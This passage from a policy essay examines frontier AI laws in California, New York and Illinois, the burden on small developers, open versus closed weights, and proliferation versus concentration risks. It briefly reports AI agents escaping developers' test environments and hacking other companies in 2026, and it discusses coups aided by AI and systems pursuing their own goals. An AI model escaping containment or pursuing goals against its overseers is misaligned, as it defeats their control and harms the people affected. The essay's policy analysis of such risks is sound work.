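Rules modelled on the leaders' habits can still favour the leaders. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so writing one takes them little extra work, while a growing rival has to start from nothing. Fixed penalties also favour the largest companies. The maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just over the $500 million line. Anthropic spends more than $3 million on compute and infrastructure in an hour. New York and Illinois also make large developers share the cost of running the regulator. New York's law calls for "pro rata shares" without saying whether these depend on revenue, and equal shares would be hardest on the smallest company.

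Not all small companies oppose regulation. The Future Society reports that some startups and small businesses objected when EU governments considered exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act. A firm that builds on someone else's model can't easily check it for faults, so it benefits if the supplier has to check. In 2025 Mistral and several much smaller developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. But Mistral also joined dozens of European companies in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years.

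Data protection law offers better evidence of how regulation affects entry than AI law does so far. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied apps on Google's store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. About a third of existing apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, so the loss wasn't necessarily all harmful. The regulation also covered businesses of every size, whereas the frontier laws were written to avoid that. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and it took effect in January 2026, too recently to measure its effect on companies that take years to build.

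Supporters of common rules reply that such rules let a careful company stay careful without losing ground to rivals. In Gan's model of a race, a rule that applies to everyone achieves much more than one developer's restraint. The state laws are a weak version of such a rule. They make large developers write safety frameworks and follow them, but each company decides how strict its own will be. A company could still respond to competition by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois' auditors will check whether a company has followed its framework, but they won't assess whether the framework is strict enough.

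### Does exempting small developers leave a gap?

The California legislature deliberately exempted small companies in SB 53. It wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

That day may come soon, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective every year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP next year. After a little over two years, it would take less than 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the EU's systemic risk threshold too. The new model would be as dangerous as the original, but neither threshold would cover it.

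Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, the basic duties will probably apply to many companies well behind the frontier.

Distillation widens the gap further. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Z.ai would also avoid the heavier duties under the revenue test, however much compute it used, because its 2025 revenue was far below $500 million. It would do so despite the strength of its GLM-5.2 model.

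Governments can change what the rules cover by designating individual models or by updating legal definitions. The EU Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the law's scope directly, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

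Lowering the compute threshold to catch dangerous small models would also catch many harmless ones. It would be better to give every new model above a modest size a short test for a few dangerous abilities, and to impose further duties only on those that fail. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation costs about $110,000. At that price, a public agency could test a hundred models a year for $11 million, less than a third of what NSF offered to coordinate NAIRR. The test would be less thorough than the tests AI companies run on frontier models, and a developer could fine-tune a model after passing it.

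### Making safety cheaper

Governments and companies can make it cheaper for small developers to meet a safety standard without lowering the standard. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in May 2024. Users supply tasks and a way to score the answers, and Inspect runs the tests on the models they choose. It can also test agents inside a sealed environment. Developers don't have to write this software themselves, and they can reuse tests that others have published.

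Inspect removes only part of the cost of evaluation. The Future Society's estimate of internal evaluation costs consists entirely of staff time, and someone still has to choose the tests, interpret the results and fix the model. Inspect also doesn't supply the compute.

Small developers can also use open safety classifiers, which are small models that read a request or an answer and flag dangerous content. Meta has published several under the name Llama Guard, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer writes. A startup that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use one of these classifiers in place of the filters that would have come with an API. If the startup lets people download its model, however, it can't make them keep the filter on.

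Shared incident reports could spare newcomers from repeating other companies' mistakes. The three state laws require frontier developers to report critical incidents, but the reports are exempt from public records laws. Regulators will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A startup might learn from a summary that agents have been escaping from test environments, but probably not which setting to change. Regulators could help more by publishing a technical account of each fault once the affected company has repaired it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

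Public agencies also test models themselves, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3. These tests may help a small developer more than they help OpenAI, which can afford its own. But the agencies choose models that matter for national security, so a startup with an ordinary model can't count on having it tested.

There is little evidence that small developers make much use of any of this. METR has moved its tests of frontier models to Inspect, which shows that a small organisation can do serious work with it, but METR doesn't sell models. Inspect was free throughout the period that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, yet most of the open-weight models they examined met none of their evaluation standards, so the price of software evidently didn't hold those developers back. They may have lacked staff or compute, or seen no reason to test more thoroughly when neither their customers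 nor the law required it. Download figures can't show how many small developers use these tools, because they don't distinguish startups from students. A survey asking small developers which tests they ran before their last release, and why they skipped the others, would be more useful and wouldn't cost much.

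## Is it more dangerous for many or for few to hold advanced AI?

The answer depends on the harm. Some attacks require only a certain level of ability, so they become more likely as more people reach it. Seizing power is more likely when only a few people control the strongest systems, because it requires an advantage over everyone else. New abilities usually appear in a few companies' models first and spread later, which gives society some time to prepare. But that time is often short, and some attacks are very hard to defend against even with plenty of warning.

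### What could go wrong if many people have it

Suppose one person in a million would use a certain AI ability to try to kill large numbers of people. If a company gives 1,000 people access, the chance that at least one of them would do this is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million people have access, about ten of them probably would. The figures are invented, but they show why wide access is risky when one person can do enormous damage alone.

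Websites that host open-weight models can remove them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual offenders. But developers can't recall the copies that people already have.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter test for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers would judge an open-weight model by the most a well-funded user could get it to do after further training. They could judge a closed model as customers receive it, with its filters and monitoring in place. An open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

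*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is somewhat reassuring about older models, but much less so about abilities that open-weight models have had for only a few months.

Wide access also makes supervision harder. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that regulators prefer to concentrate on very large training runs because few developers can afford them, the data centres are difficult to hide, and the amount of compute gives an early indication of how capable the model will be. None of these conditions would hold for a small model with dangerous abilities, so it would escape notice.

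### How soon do dangerous abilities become cheap?

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, examined test results for more than 5,000 open language models. The model size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Developers sometimes tune their models to popular tests, so useful ability may have spread more slowly than the scores suggest.

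Puri then estimated how much computing power criminals would need for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Starting from real cases, such as automated posting about Brexit, Puri worked out how much text, sound and imagery each involved, measured the computation needed to generate it, and varied the uncertain quantities to get a range. One older data-centre chip or one high-end Apple computer could handle much of that range. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates.

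So limits on computing power are unlikely to prevent these crimes. The study doesn't show that small models are good enough for such campaigns to succeed. Puri says this is not fully proven, but cites an experiment in which models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Puri also found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, takes more compute than any of the campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would also block this work at universities and startups.

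The case for restricting access to advanced AI rests mainly on the risk of catastrophes, though fraud and disinformation are also serious. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120b model before releasing the weights in August 2025. On practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models, some of them open, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These results suggest that keeping the best closed models private would withhold little of this particular knowledge. They don't show that a novice could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and manual skill.

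Open-weight models can also make cyber attacks much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. The two models did about equally well on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both always completed, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse on long simulated attacks, and AISI cautions that open models may not match the big jump in ability that the leading closed models made in April 2026.

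### What could go wrong if only a few have it

In 2023 several researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued that these measures could be more dangerous than the risks they were meant to address. He reasoned that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always be put to harmful use, so the only way to guarantee safety is to keep the model itself private and offer the public a restricted service.

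People inside the company would still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service. Others who wanted that power would have to train their own model or steal one. Howard feared that the most powerful technology in history would end up with whoever had the most money or the fewest scruples. Those people could use it to build better models, so their lead would grow until they were perhaps more powerful than any state. He also thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

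Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and protect sensitive facilities, such as chemical laboratories, while experts everywhere used open models to look for threats. The divide he feared has been narrower than he expected so far, because open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. He also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That argument now looks weak, because in 2026 AI agents escaped from their developers' own tests and hacked into other companies. Rules that applied only to finished products would not have covered those tests.

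Worry about private power has since become more common. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes frontier AI companies as powerful actors that can change global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

One fear is that AI could make it easier to seize a country. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse to take part. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer willing people. The plotters could be company executives or members of a government that controlled the systems. No such coup has happened, so this fear rests on reasoning about future systems.

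Another developer makes such a takeover harder only if its systems are nearly as strong as the leader's and it doesn't depend on the leader for chips or models. A thousand startups that rent one company's model can't do much to restrain that company. Internal controls, such as requiring several people to approve any change to a powerful system's instructions, may matter more.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that outside organisations had no way to track or assess the systems that AI companies used in their own research. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help with this.

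### One fault in every copy

Concentration also increases the damage a single fault can do. Imagine that 100 hospitals all use the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that shuts down every hospital using it. Now suppose the hospitals split equally among ten models that fail independently, each with the same 1 per cent chance. On average, one hospital a year shuts down in both cases. With ten models, the chance of a shutdown each year rises to about 10 per cent, but a shutdown usually affects only ten hospitals, and the other ninety can take their patients.

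Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that restricting who can create models might produce such single points of failure. They added that security flaws in closed models might go unnoticed because outsiders can't examine them. He also cites two other researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that a "monoculture" of a few models could worsen security risks.

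Open weights make faults easier to find, but they don't make systems more varied if everyone builds on the same model. Newcomers therefore protect most against shared faults when they train their own models on different data, which is also the most expensive way to enter the market.

### Leaders first, everyone else later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, take a position between these two fears. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys a certain amount of compute, and its algorithms turn that compute into performance *p*:

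*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> is how much compute a dollar buys, and *f*<sub>a</sub> is how much performance the developer gets from that compute. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Small developers eventually reach today's frontier, but by then the leaders have usually advanced further.

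The table illustrates this with a dangerous ability that first appears in a $700 million training run. It uses the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, under which the cost of a given level of performance falls by about three quarters each year.

| Budget for a training run | When it can produce the ability | Effective compute that $700 million buys by then |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | Now | Same as now |
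| $10 million | After 3.1 years | 70 times as much |
| $100,000 | After 6.5 years | 7,000 times as much |

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want leading developers to use this period to test their models thoroughly and warn governments of what is coming. Developers could also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

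The critical period is usually shorter than the table shows, because the table's figures hold only if everyone trains their own model. A group with $100,000 doesn't have to wait six years if a richer company publishes a similar model's weights in four months. The delay therefore depends much more on what developers choose to release than on the cost of training.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to models. She argues that this can't last, because terrorists need only a fixed level of AI capability, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares it to a world where a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary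 plot of land are enough. Governments would have to watch ever more people, with declining success.

Toner would still delay the spread of dangerous abilities for a while. Governments can also gain time by anticipating them. If tests predict an ability six months before it first appears, and open-weight models acquire it six months after that, defenders have a year to prepare.

### When the delay doesn't help

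The delay is least useful where attack is much easier than defence, as may be the case in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Even when a cure exists, manufacturing it and treating millions of people takes a long time.

Defenders look better placed in cyber security, since they can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems first. But a hospital or power company may need years to replace old software, and six months' warning isn't enough. Companies might also have to give a defensive AI system access to sensitive networks and let it act without waiting for human approval, which creates new risks.

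Leading developers can lose their advantage in performance when a task has a natural ceiling. Computer programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually match the leaders at it. The leaders' remaining advantage would be enough chips to run many more copies of their models.

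The leading developers may not notice a dangerous ability in time, or may not be the first to develop it. They can release a model before anyone knows everything it can do. Some dangerous abilities might also appear first in small, specialised models. DeepMind trained its protein model AlphaFold with roughly a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Finally, the strategy assumes that the leaders can control their own systems. If an AI system might pursue goals of its own, its developer can't safely rely on it for defence. Waiting would help only if researchers learned to control such systems before more people could build them. Toner is less hopeful about adapting to such systems, because people have no experience of managing machines more capable than themselves.

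Even when the delay works, only a few companies have the new ability while defenders prepare, which is the situation Howard feared. A longer delay protects better against misuse but also gives those companies more time to abuse their position.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, to a few users first and others later | Gives defenders time | Limits how long the developer keeps an exclusive advantage |
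| Vetted access for approved people | Excludes most likely offenders | Gives more power to whoever approves them |
| Checks on large compute customers | Might reveal a dangerous training run | Gives cloud companies more control over their rivals |
| Public oversight of a few leading developers | Finds some dangers early | Lets outsiders check the companies, but gives the state more power |
| Stronger defences throughout society | Reduces the harm from any attacker | Doesn't require anyone to control access |

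Staged release is probably the easiest of these to defend, because it serves both aims if the developer keeps to a timetable. A first stage with no set end amounts to restricted access. Developers could publish the conditions for moving to the next stage, such as repairs to widely used software, so that others can tell whether a delay is still justified.

Vetting works well when approved users can do a lot of good with the ability, as with people who protect hospitals' computers. The developer has a commercial interest in whom it approves, so an independent body would judge applicants, especially competitors, more fairly. Without one, vetting could become another barrier to entry.

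Cloud companies can already turn customers away. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest providers verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. If these checks covered only very large purchases, they would hardly affect a university or small startup. They also wouldn't catch the campaigns Puri studied, which can run on a home computer.

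Overseeing the leading developers is the most direct way to address both dangers, because the worst misuse risks and the greatest private power arise in the same few companies. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect those companies to remain important to regulators even as older abilities spread, because new dangers will usually appear there first. Oversight has to cover how these companies use AI internally as well as what they sell.

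Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about the state. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting access gains a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to control open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

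Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spread defences across society. Governments could pay people to report flaws in public systems, help schools and hospitals test their security, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the measures need money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has not been good at providing.

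*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) adds that governments need to measure whether each defence works and then reassess the risks. A government could use these measurements to decide when to widen access. For example, if hospitals still fail tests against last year's models, the government has a reason to ask developers to delay the next release.

### Studying a model, using it and owning its weights

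Access to advanced AI takes several forms, though much of the argument treats it as one. People can study a model without being free to use it as they like, and they can use it without having its weights. Each kind of access carries different risks, and a government or developer can widen one without widening the others.

Researchers can study a model's inner workings on a secure computer that belongs to the developer or a public agency, without taking a copy of the model. Somebody might still leak the weights or a dangerous finding, but the developer can reduce this risk by approving the researchers and recording what they do. This access helps safety research and makes companies' claims easier to check, without adding a competitor.

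Millions of people can use a model through an API while the supplier keeps its safeguards in place. Wider use does little to reduce concentration, though, because the supplier keeps the full model and can change the terms at any time.

Owning the weights gives people the most independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) emphasises that poorer countries can download a model they could never afford to train and adapt it on ordinary servers. It also concludes that these benefits are inseparable from the security risks, because the same weights let anyone remove the safeguards. That is true of any one model, but a developer can choose which models to release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times as large as others. A small model that translates medical advice can be very useful to a clinic while adding almost nothing to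 what an attacker already has.

A developer could therefore publish the weights of its weaker models, sell filtered access to its strongest one, and let approved researchers examine that model on a secure computer. Newcomers would have models to build on, and outsiders could look for faults in the strongest one. The developer would still control that model, so this arrangement would also need public oversight.
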